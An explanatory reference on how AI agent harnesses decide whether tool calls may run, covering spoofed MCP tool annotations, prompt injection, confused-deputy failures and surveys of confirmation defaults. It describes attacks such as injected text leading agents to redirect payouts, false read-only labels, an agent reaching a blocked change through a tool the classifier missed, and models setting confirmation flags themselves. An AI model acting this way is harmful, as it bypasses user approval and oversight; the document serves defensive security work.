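# Trust boundaries and spoofed capability reports in AI agent tool and plugin systems

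## How an agent decides whether a tool may act

An AI agent is a language model, which only produces text, joined to software that can act on that text. This software, called the harness, passes the user's request to the model, performs any actions it finds in the reply, and returns the results so the model can continue. Each action goes through a tool, a function that does something such as delete a file or send a message. The model can name a tool, but only the harness can run it. Some tools come with the harness. Others come from plugins, which are third-party code or instructions that a user installs into the harness, or from servers, which are separate programs that offer tools over a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's documents call the harness the host.

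Because tools can do damage, harnesses contain guards, which are checks that allow a proposed action, refuse it or ask the user. The decision depends on facts such as whether the tool changes anything, what kind of device is calling and whether the user has already agreed. Some guards take these facts from a self-report, which is a statement by a tool, plugin, device or model about its own properties, abilities or permissions. Anyone who can write the report can falsify it. Spoofing is supplying a false report or identity to make a guard decide wrongly. A trust boundary is the point past which a program can't assume that what it receives is true, and an agent has more of these boundaries than most software.

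### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old newsletters out of a mailbox, and a mail server provides the tools over MCP.

Before the model does anything, the harness requests a list of tools from the server. Under the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), the server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments, plus optional annotations, which are labels describing how the tool behaves. All of this text comes from the server itself. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that the typical harness then shows the model the entire list, so a user who connected the server to search messages may also have given the model a tool that deletes all of them.

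The harness next assembles the context, the text the model will read: standing instructions from the developer, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, including whatever earlier tools returned. The model replies with the name of a tool and some arguments, here perhaps the delete tool and a list of messages. At this point, no messages have been deleted. Joshi (2026) calls this reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*.

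The harness then checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and the guard decides whether the call may run. *CAGE* (2026) describes this process in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the harness validates the call, checks permissions, runs the tool (optionally in a sandbox that limits what it can reach) and stores a transcript. In Claude Code's auto mode, reads run without approval and edits inside the project may skip the classifier. Shell commands and actions on the outside world go to the classifier, which labels them safe, unsafe or in need of the user's approval. After an allowed call runs, its result becomes text in the context and the loop starts again.

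MCP leaves this decision almost entirely to whoever builds the harness. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, but the specification only strongly recommends ("SHOULD") that a person be able to deny a call. Two harnesses can therefore both conform to MCP even if only one requires approval before a deletion.

So the security of the call comes down to what the guard reads, and who could have written it.

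| What the guard may read | Who writes it | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer to an approval request | The user | Whoever supplies the text of the question |
| The user's private settings | The user | Any program that can write to the settings file |
| Settings files inside a project | Any contributor to the project | Whoever sent the user the project |
| The tool's name and arguments in a call | The model | The author of any text the model has read |
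| Tool descriptions and annotations | The tool server | Whoever later takes over the server |
| A plugin's name and description of itself | The plugin's author | Whoever distributes the plugin |
| A web page, email or tool result | Its author | Anyone who can post or reply there |
| The identity behind the call | The harness, if it attaches the identity itself | The model, if the identity travels as an argument |

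Project settings and identity are both easy to get wrong. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats a settings file inside a project as untrusted, along with file contents and command output, because any contributor to the project can change it, even though it looks like the user's own configuration. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the platform attaches the agent's registered identity to every call, outside the arguments that the agent controls. If the account or customer number is an ordinary argument, the model fills it in, so the guard relies on a value chosen by the agent it is checking.

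Such rules are easier to write down than to meet. Joshi turned 30 harness decisions into a checklist and applied it to his own harness. It met 11 items and failed 14, and 5 went untested. The harness kept plugins from granting themselves rights before the user trusted them, but it failed the item on marking outside text as data. Joshi assessed only his own harness, so we can conclude little about others.

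### Prompt injection

The table shows that people who write web pages and emails can influence the model's tool calls. They can do this through prompt injection, which *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) defines as manipulating a model's inputs to make it behave in unintended ways. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text in a page, a document or a tool's result for the agent to read, without ever talking to the agent.

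Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's page reach the model as text in one context. A harness can label the parts, and models can learn to respect the labels, but the model still uses learned judgement to decide which sentences to follow, and the attacker can write the page to influence that judgement. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) detected cues about a text's source in the internal states of four open-weight models. These cues may reflect little more than position and formatting, and in some configurations models made the tool call even when the cues were present or the model expressed doubt when asked.

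In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested a proprietary assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub. When the error report in an issue did not match the code in the repository, the assistant often accepted the report, even though anyone allowed to open an issue could have written it.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and fifteen flagship models in 19%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. The ratio between the groups deserves little weight, because these are sandbox attempts from a single author's benchmark and the comparison has no confidence interval. Distrust is justified whatever the ratio, because even a model that scored 0% has resisted only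 the attacks that were tried, and the guard cannot tell from a well-formed call whether injected text caused it. Once a model has read untrusted text, the guard has to treat the model's next call as if whoever wrote that text might have written the call.

### The confused deputy

The underlying mistake is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

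Every check worked as intended. The compiler was allowed to write to the directory, and users were allowed to name an output file. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its own permission and that of whoever ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He rejects the obvious patches. The compiler cannot refuse all files in the system directory, since some user may have a legitimate reason to write to one, and banning the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. When he last wrote down the system's rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

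An agent is a deputy of this kind because it holds the user's credentials and takes suggestions from strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three changes since Hardy: the program making the decision is now probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority is spread over people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was restricted to reading, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify who is calling but cannot tell that the request came from an email.

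Mellafe Zuvic looked for the same gap in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools the model can see. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they don't match, though a developer can add this check. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, the model issued a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. The only evidence that the call was in order came from the model itself, but the call went through LangChain's default path because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

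### Two meanings of "capability"

Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a word that causes a lot of confusion in this area because it has two unrelated meanings.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 computer security tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. Each capability identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so the compiler could not accidentally apply its own permission to the user's file.

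In ordinary speech, and in most writing about AI, a capability is an ability. MCP uses this sense in "capability negotiation", an exchange in which client and server declare the features they support. An object capability is more like a ticket, because holding it gives permission to act. A warning elsewhere in the MCP specification uses this second sense: a handle, a string by which a server refers to something like an open shopping basket, is "a name, not a capability". A capability report only describes abilities, and anyone can write one, so a guard that grants permission because of a report is relying on a description when it needs an object capability.

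### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also collected eight design principles for protection systems, and two of them cover most of what a guard needs.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system starts from no access and lists the conditions for granting it. The argument for this is that the designer's mistakes are more likely to be noticed. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse someone who should have been let in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's payment guard had the second kind of fault. It refused any amount above a ceiling, but the special value that computers use for "not a number" is not above anything, so it passed. The corrected version allows an amount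 only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A single unchecked path defeats it, and *CAGE* cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode that found one: the agent could make the same change through a tool that the classifier did not check. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that stores the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A harness that stores a user's "always allow" is such a scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder also conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent harness can trace a call to the model, but not to the source of the text that led the model to make it.

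### A test for guards

The two principles say how a guard should be built, but not what it may do with a self-report. The following test is this reference's own formulation. Order the guard's possible outcomes from strict to permissive: refuse, ask, allow. Let *h* be the facts that the harness has established for itself, *r* a self-report, and G(*h*, *r*) the guard's decision. The guard resists spoofing by the reporter if, for every possible report *r*,

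G(*h*, *r*) ≤ G(*h*, no report),

where ≤ means "is no more permissive than".

A guard might ask the user about any tool that comes with no report, allow tools reported as read-only, and refuse tools reported as destructive. For the mail server's delete tool, the outcome with no report is "ask". If the server reports the tool as read-only, the outcome becomes "allow", which is more permissive, so the guard fails the test. It fails even if this server is honest, because the test is about how the guard would handle a false report.

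Any guard that fails can be repaired by computing both decisions, with the report and without it, and taking the stricter.

| Report from the server | Original guard | Repaired guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | Ask |
| "Read-only" | Allow | Ask |
| "Destructive" | Refuse | Refuse |

If a guard passes the test, a reporter can do no better than stay silent, which is always an option, so lying gains it nothing. An untrusted report can therefore add restrictions, but the guard cannot safely use it to skip a user prompt. This makes such reports less useful, because reducing prompts is much of the reason to want them.

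A guard that allows everything passes the test trivially, so the test also needs fail-safe defaults, under which silence leads to "ask" or "refuse". It also depends on separating *h* from *r* correctly. A server's claim is still only a claim after the harness copies it into its own database. Mellafe Zuvic applies the same requirement to policy, no part of which may come from the model's output, even indirectly. A claim can still be useful if the harness can check it against something. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) compares a model's description of what an action will do with facts held by the application, and bases permission on those facts.

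MCP requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers". In the test's terms, the user's decision to trust a server belongs to *h*. If a guard then lets that server's labels remove prompts, the server can spoof the guard. This may be a sensible risk when the user wrote the server.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, an earlier paper by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, defines a closely related property, freedom from confused-deputy attacks, for programs in a formal language. It relates this property to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence trusted results. The test here is weaker because it lets the report make the decision stricter. As a result, someone who can tamper with another party's report can get a harmless tool blocked.

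A monitor can also enforce permissions correctly and still fail to prevent harm. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested a monitor outside the model that rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and allowed no deletions outside the permitted scope in 1,350 sandbox trials. But in 31 of 42 trials on the confused-deputy pattern, the agent deleted files inside that scope, because the attacker only had to persuade the model to use a permission it already had.

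"Ask" is less safe than its place in the middle of the order suggests. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in GitHub issues so that the displayed page looked harmless while the assistant read the full text, and they concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Sometimes there is nobody to ask, because a schedule or another agent started the work. The guard then has to refuse instead, and it must also not rely on a self-report to tell whether a person is present. Under Joshi's rule, a turn counts as watched only if it carries a mark that the harness puts on messages the person typed.

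## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol: labels written by the tool's own server

An MCP server can attach annotations to each of its tools, and the harness may use them to decide whether to interrupt the user. These annotations are clearly self-reports, because the server that writes them also carries out the call. MCP has no mechanism for comparing them with the tool's code.

### The four hints and their defaults

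The protocol's revision of 26 March 2025 introduced tool annotations. Besides a display title, there are four annotations, each either true or false. The table uses the definitions in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of data types for the official Python library, generated from the protocol's schema.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
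| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes (false means it only adds things) | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The second and third hints matter only when readOnlyHint is false, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything. On the mail server from the earlier example, an honest author would label the search tool read-only and the delete tool destructive. The delete tool is also idempotent, because deleting the same messages twice has the same effect as deleting them once, though an idempotent tool can still do a lot of damage.

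If a tool has no annotations, the harness should assume that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities. This is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Because every default in the table is the more worrying value, a server can only change one by claiming that the tool is safer. Declaring a tool destructive repeats the default, which helps only if the harness treats declared danger more strictly than a missing annotation. Otherwise, the four fields add information only through claims that a dishonest author would want to make.

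The harness also has to apply the defaults itself. In the Python types, an omitted hint arrives as an empty value, and the default appears only in a comment. A check that asks for approval only if destructiveHint is true therefore treats a missing hint as safe, which is the opposite of the specified default. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog by Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), reports that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

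### The dispute over untrusted labels

While the original proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable", though he thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title.

Hosmer's position raises the question of why annotations belong in a public standard. If they count only between parties that already trust each other, those parties could agree on private labels and put them in MCP's field for private metadata. Hungerford and colleagues answer that, in practice, off-the-shelf harnesses do not read unfamiliar keys. A company that buys its harness from one firm and writes its own servers needs labels that both the harness and the servers support.

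The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, have clients distrust annotations by default, and let each client decide how much to trust a given server. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 keeps this arrangement, including the exception for trusted servers. It removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, among other things, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints or the trust rule.

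A comment in the schema is stricter than the rule itself, stating that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. Read literally, this means a harness can't respond to an unknown server's "destructive" label by adding a prompt. That seems stricter than security requires, since the earlier test allows an untrusted report to add restrictions.

The compromise depends on which servers count as trusted, but it gives harness builders little help in deciding that. Most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust. If a user installs an unfamiliar server just to try it out, the client will trust every label that server sends, even though the user was never asked about them. The harness cannot rely on the server's stated name either, because names need not be unique and the specification warns against using them to tell servers apart.

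Hosmer may also have been right about the title, which Hungerford and colleagues regard as safe because they think the worst outcome is a bad display name. Under the schema, clients should show a tool's title in preference to its name. A harness that does so in an approval prompt may ask the user to approve "Tidy mailbox" when the tool deletes messages, so the title can affect a security decision by misleading the user.

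### Hint or contract

The maintainers' post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract, which the post would put in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime rather than in an annotation. A harness that must be certain a tool cannot send data out needs network controls or a sandbox.

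This distinction is a bigger problem for the existing hints than the post acknowledges. The post suggests that a client might skip the confirmation dialog based on readOnlyHint, and it describes controlling such dialogs as the most common use of annotations today. Skipping the dialog is only safe if the label is true, so by the post's criterion the most common use of annotations requires a contract. The maintainers would reply that only labels from trusted servers should have this effect. That is fair, but the guarantee then comes from whatever made the server trustworthy, such as the company's control over its code, and the label only conveys information.

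openWorldHint holds up better. A harness can treat the output of an open-world tool as possibly hostile, and a label that is wrong in this direction only makes the harness more careful. Its weakness is vagueness: "external" may mean outside the company network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

### Proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

None of the four hints covers whether a tool reads private data, which is one part of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Prompt injection can make an agent with all three read the data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. No label on a single tool can describe this danger, because it comes from the combination.

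Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, two of them with draft status. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one of the drafts, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using MCP in production. The other draft would add a wider set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three proposals, unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint, were at an earlier stage. The July revision included none of the five.

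An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, among others, is considering the proposals together. There are six proposals, according to the group's charter on the Model Context Protocol site. The group can only recommend changes, and it has not decided whether annotations should be able to change between calls or appear on a tool's results.

One label under discussion would mark tools that see untrusted data. Once such a tool had run, the harness would treat the session as tainted and require approval for anything that could send data out. This label can only add restrictions, so a server can't loosen them by applying it falsely. However, a dishonest server could omit it. To prevent that, the harness has to assume that unlabelled tools see untrusted data. Then only a label marking a tool as free of untrusted data would change the harness's behavior,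 and a dishonest server could apply that label falsely, which is the same problem the original four annotations have.

### How Codex CLI turns labels into decisions

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. An April 2026 article on Daniel Vaughan's Codex site, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, explains its treatment of annotations with reference to OpenAI's documentation. It is a second-hand account, and Codex may have changed since. By this account, a call passes through the following steps:

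1. The user may have switched off destructive or open-world tools for a particular app. Codex then refuses any tool from that app that declares itself to be of that kind, without offering a prompt.
2. If the tool declares itself destructive, Codex always requires approval, even if the tool also declares itself read-only.
3. If the tool declares itself read-only, Codex may run it without approval under its more permissive approval policies.
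4. For other tools, an open-world label may bring extra scrutiny, and the user's general approval policy settles the rest.
5. When the user chooses "Allow and remember", Codex stores the approval for the rest of the session and skips the prompt for later calls to the same tool.

The article contradicts itself about tools that declare themselves both read-only and destructive. Its text gives priority to the destructive label, as in step 2, but its flowchart checks for read-only first and would let the call through. The flowchart is closer to the specification, which gives destructiveHint no meaning on a read-only tool. The text's rule is safer, but it only works if Codex checks what the server explicitly declared. If Codex treated a missing destructiveHint as true at this step, a tool labelled only as read-only would still need approval.

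Step 5 weakens the prompts from the earlier steps. Codex stores the approval under the server, the connector (the app's entry in Codex) and the tool's name, without the arguments. A user who approves the deletion of one newsletter this way has approved any later deletion in that session, including one that an injected instruction triggers.

### Three servers under one rule

Suppose an honest author, a careless author and a dishonest author each write a mail server with the same delete tool. The harness applies the specification's defaults and lets tools labeled read-only run without approval. The table lists the careless author twice, once for each of two kinds of carelessness.

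| Author | Label on the delete tool | What the harness assumes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Destructive | May delete | Ask |
| Careless, writes no labels | None | May delete | Ask |
| Careless, copies the search tool's label | Read-only | Changes nothing | Run without asking |
| Liar | Read-only | Changes nothing | Run without asking |

The defaults work for the author who writes nothing. That author's search tool also triggers a prompt, which is annoying but safe. The defaults do nothing for the last two authors, because a default only fills an empty field. In the notation of the earlier test, cautious defaults make G(*h*, no report) strict, but spoofing depends on what G does with every other report. The harness also receives the same data from the liar as from the author who copied the wrong label, so it cannot distinguish an attack from a mistake.

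A dishonest author could also tell a smaller lie, declaring that the delete tool only adds things and stays within a closed domain. That would move the tool from "always ask" to the user's general policy, which may be lenient. The switch in step 1, which turns off an app's destructive tools, won't help. Codex uses the same labels to decide which tools are destructive, so the mislabeled tool would stay on.

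A tool can cause harm even when its labels are accurate. A tool that fetches web pages can be correctly labeled read-only, yet the address it requests can carry private text to whoever runs the site. The article's flowchart doesn't check whether a read-only tool is also open-world. To catch this, the harness would have to consider both labels together, along with what the agent has already read in that session.

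### What servers declare

How often these cases arise depends on how servers use the labels, which two studies have measured. In the larger study, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They found 9,234 servers that offered a remote address and requested each server's list of tools without calling any. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Nearly all the rest failed to connect.

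A single publisher accounts for much of the use of annotations. It published 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. Across all the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. Without that publisher, those shares fall to about 53% and 30%.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
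| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Declares a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row is the largest publisher's template. The census did not check whether the template is accurate for those tools. It may be, but the presence of a label is weak evidence that anyone considered that particular tool.

The last row, which hardly depends on the publisher, counts only tools explicitly labelled destructive, so more than 3% of tools may be able to destroy something. destructiveHint appears on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly next to a read-only label, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools carry a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1% of all tools set it to true. A harness that follows the defaults must also treat unlabelled tools as destructive, which brings the share to at least 29%, or about half without the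 largest publisher. Roughly nine in ten of those tools count as destructive only because their authors left out the labels. Such a harness will therefore mostly ask for confirmation because of missing labels, which gives its builders a reason to relax the defaults, even though they are the only part of the scheme that protects against an unknown server.

Trofimov and Novikov focused mainly on whether an agent can recover when a call goes wrong, and even accurate hints are not enough for that. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. No hint lets the agent check whether the payment went through or reverse it. idempotentHint would indicate that paying again is safe, but the annotations provide no identifier that would let the server recognize the second request as a repeat.

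The second study covers servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers published through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 195 started and 194 offered tools. Every tool had annotations on 72 of those servers and none did on the other 122, though an earlier unreleased run had found four servers with annotations on only some tools. Overall, 58.8% of tools had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers. Surveys of well-known servers therefore probably overstate how common annotations are.

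The two studies agree reasonably well when the largest publisher is excluded, with about half of remote tools and somewhat more than half of local ones unlabelled. Both could measure only the servers that responded, roughly half in each case. More importantly for a guard, both counted the labels servers declared without checking whether they were accurate.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Checking whether a tool's description is true requires comparing it with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,214 Python servers, using a program called DCIChecker. The program extracts each tool's name, arguments and text description, collects the code that runs when the tool is called, and gives both to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the model's answer depends on how the question is worded, DCIChecker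 asks once whether the description and code are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent, then uses a third query to settle any disagreement. In a hand-labelled sample, the first question alone found only 47% of the real inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it flagged weren't real.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%), or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description to compare. The flagged tools were spread over 775 servers, or 35% of all servers.

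The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. DCIChecker passed about 15,000 tools, so at the same rate it would have missed nearly 400 cases. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the rate at about 13% of the tools with a description, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses.

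Most of these inconsistencies would not mislead a guard. In the largest group, 35.4% of the flagged tools, the description claimed functions that the code did not contain, which is a nuisance for the user but gives the tool no extra power. Undeclared side effects, which accounted for 24.8% of the flagged tools (about 470), are more relevant. They include lasting changes to the system, data sent to outside parties and heavy use of resources. In one of the paper's examples, a file search tool also loosens the permissions on the directory it searches. If the tool's author had labelled it from its description, readOnlyHint would be wrongly set to true.

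Shi and colleagues did not test the four hints themselves, so their rate cannot be applied directly to them. A true-or-false label is easier to get right than a paragraph of text, but it is also easier to copy without thinking. The study does show that false self-reports are common enough to matter even without an attacker, since code can change while its description stays the same. The problem was also concentrated in 183 servers, 8% of the total, which each had three or more inconsistent tools and together accounted for 60% of all cases. This lends some support to MCP's approach of deciding on trust for a whole server at a time, provided that someone examines the server first.

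### Where annotations are useful

Annotations are easiest to justify when one company runs both the harness and the servers. If that company wrote the mail server, reviewed its code and put it behind a login, it can use a read-only label to pass on what it already knows. Letting the search tool run without a prompt then adds little security risk, and a user who sees fewer prompts is more likely to read the one about deletion carefully. The label can still become outdated, but the company can check it whenever the code changes.

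A harness could also use labels to warn users in an approval prompt that a tool's server has marked it destructive, or to let users hide every tool that isn't marked read-only. When Hungerford and colleagues wrote in March 2026, no MCP client offered filtering by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

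The maintainers also propose feeding annotations into a policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules to each call. Such a rule might block open-world tools once the session has touched private data. They argue that the hints need not be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other signals. That holds when the other signals can overrule the label. For instance, if the engine can confirm that the mail server's credential only permits reading, a false read-only label does no harm, because the mail system will refuse any attempt to delete mail. If the engine has nothing to compare the label with, it still relies on the server's own description.

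Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, so they hardly notice annotations, while companies adopting MCP want many more of them. The maintainers advise harness developers to use labels from untrusted servers to inform the user and to rely on deterministic controls for safety, which suits both groups.

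## Confirmation before destructive calls: a study of who asks the user

An annotation can only describe a tool. A server's author who wants a person to approve each deletion can also have the server request approval, because MCP lets servers ask the user questions through the harness. The user may therefore get a question from the harness, the server, both or neither. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and harnesses to find out how often each case occurs.

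The study found that some client developers and some server developers rely on the other side to ask the user for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its developer notes, MCP clients "gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't.

### How a server asks the user

MCP calls the server's question an elicitation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), it works as follows:

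1. With each request, the harness declares whether it supports elicitation. It can support forms, which it displays itself, or web links, which take the user to a page outside the harness.
2. The server receives a call to, say, its delete tool. It returns a question instead of a result.
3. The harness shows the question and names the server that sent it. The user accepts, declines or closes the dialog.
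4. The harness repeats the call with the user's response attached, and the server decides whether to carry it out.

Before the July 2026 revision, the server sent its own request to the harness during a call, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*.

The declaration in step 1 is a capability report that the harness writes and the server reads. If it is missing, the server must not send the question and has to decide without the user. The specification requires servers to handle a harness that cannot process an elicitation, but it sets no rule for whether to proceed (fail open) or refuse (fail closed).

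Yao and colleagues describe a database server that fails open. Its tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm only if the harness supports elicitation. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay elicitations nor show their own confirmation prompt. With either one, the tool can delete the database without asking anyone, even though the server's author wrote a confirmation question.

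This server passes the earlier test for guards only trivially, because silence already leads to "allow". The fault is that the default is not fail-safe.

The server also has no proof that a person answered. The harness sends the answer, and the harness can be any program. For example, the sample client in the Python documentation automatically accepts every elicitation with a fixed answer. Elicitation therefore protects users from a misled model only if the harness passes the question to the user and returns the user's answer.

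### Five tiers of confirmation

Yao and colleagues call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They sorted these tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings. The table illustrates each tier with the mail server's delete tool from the earlier examples.

| Tier | What the delete tool does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
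|---|---|---|
| T0 | Deletes at once and has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Deletes at once but has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Deletes if the call carries a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the harness can relay the question, and otherwise deletes | 0.2% |
| T4 | Deletes only after a person has answered | 0.5% |

T2 looks safer than it is. A typical T2 tool refuses the first call and tells the caller to repeat it with an argument such as confirm=true. But the caller is the model, which can set this argument without asking the user. The flag is therefore only the model's own report that the action has been confirmed. It fails the earlier test because the server refuses without the report and deletes with it. Some T2 servers instead return a preview and a token for the model to send back, which has the same weakness.

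A model may set the flag without waiting for the refusal. When a user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user. The user wanted the note deleted, so the flag did no harm, but it added no confirmation beyond the original request.

### How many servers confirm

The estimates in the table come from the official MCP registry, which listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues narrowed these to 17,554 public, unarchived originals in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and drew 800 more at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code.

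The researchers set aside 100 tools used to develop the program, then drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer study. Two language models from different companies classified each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 to be destructive.

Two people then classified 60 of these tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the tier for 58 tools. They also agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had called the other five destructive, but the people considered their actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. To test the models on cases where the right tier was known, the researchers also altered the confirmation code of 20 tools, left four unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all of them correctly.

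The weaker part of the method is the program that flagged the tools. It flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in 40 repositories that the models went through in full. With the missed tools added, Yao and colleagues estimate that about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43 to 88% for T0 alone. The total is more stable, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out.

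Only 36 of the 1,000 server repositories mention elicitation, and 19 contain tools that ask the user before a destructive action by default. Those 19 repositories have 168 such tools. If the harness cannot relay the question, 30 of the tools proceed anyway, 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set, and 38 refuse. About three-quarters of the tools can therefore run without an answer from the user.

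### What harnesses do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source harnesses. Of these, 25 are finished applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are development kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through each harness's source code, assuming default settings. A second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the harnesses and reached the same result for each.

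| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Development kits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven harnesses that ask the user include Google's Gemini CLI and the code editors VS Code and Zed. Codex CLI is the one that decides from annotations, using a rule close to the one described earlier. In the other harnesses with fixed rules, labeling a tool destructive did not affect whether the harness asked the user, so a tool author who relies on the label alone, as in T1, gains nothing from it.

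The result for development kits is less alarming than it looks, because 12 of the 16 offer either an approval option or a place where a programmer can insert a check before a call. Their makers regard approval as the programmer's job. But a programmer who follows the minimal documented example gets an agent with no approval step, and has to know the step is missing to add it.

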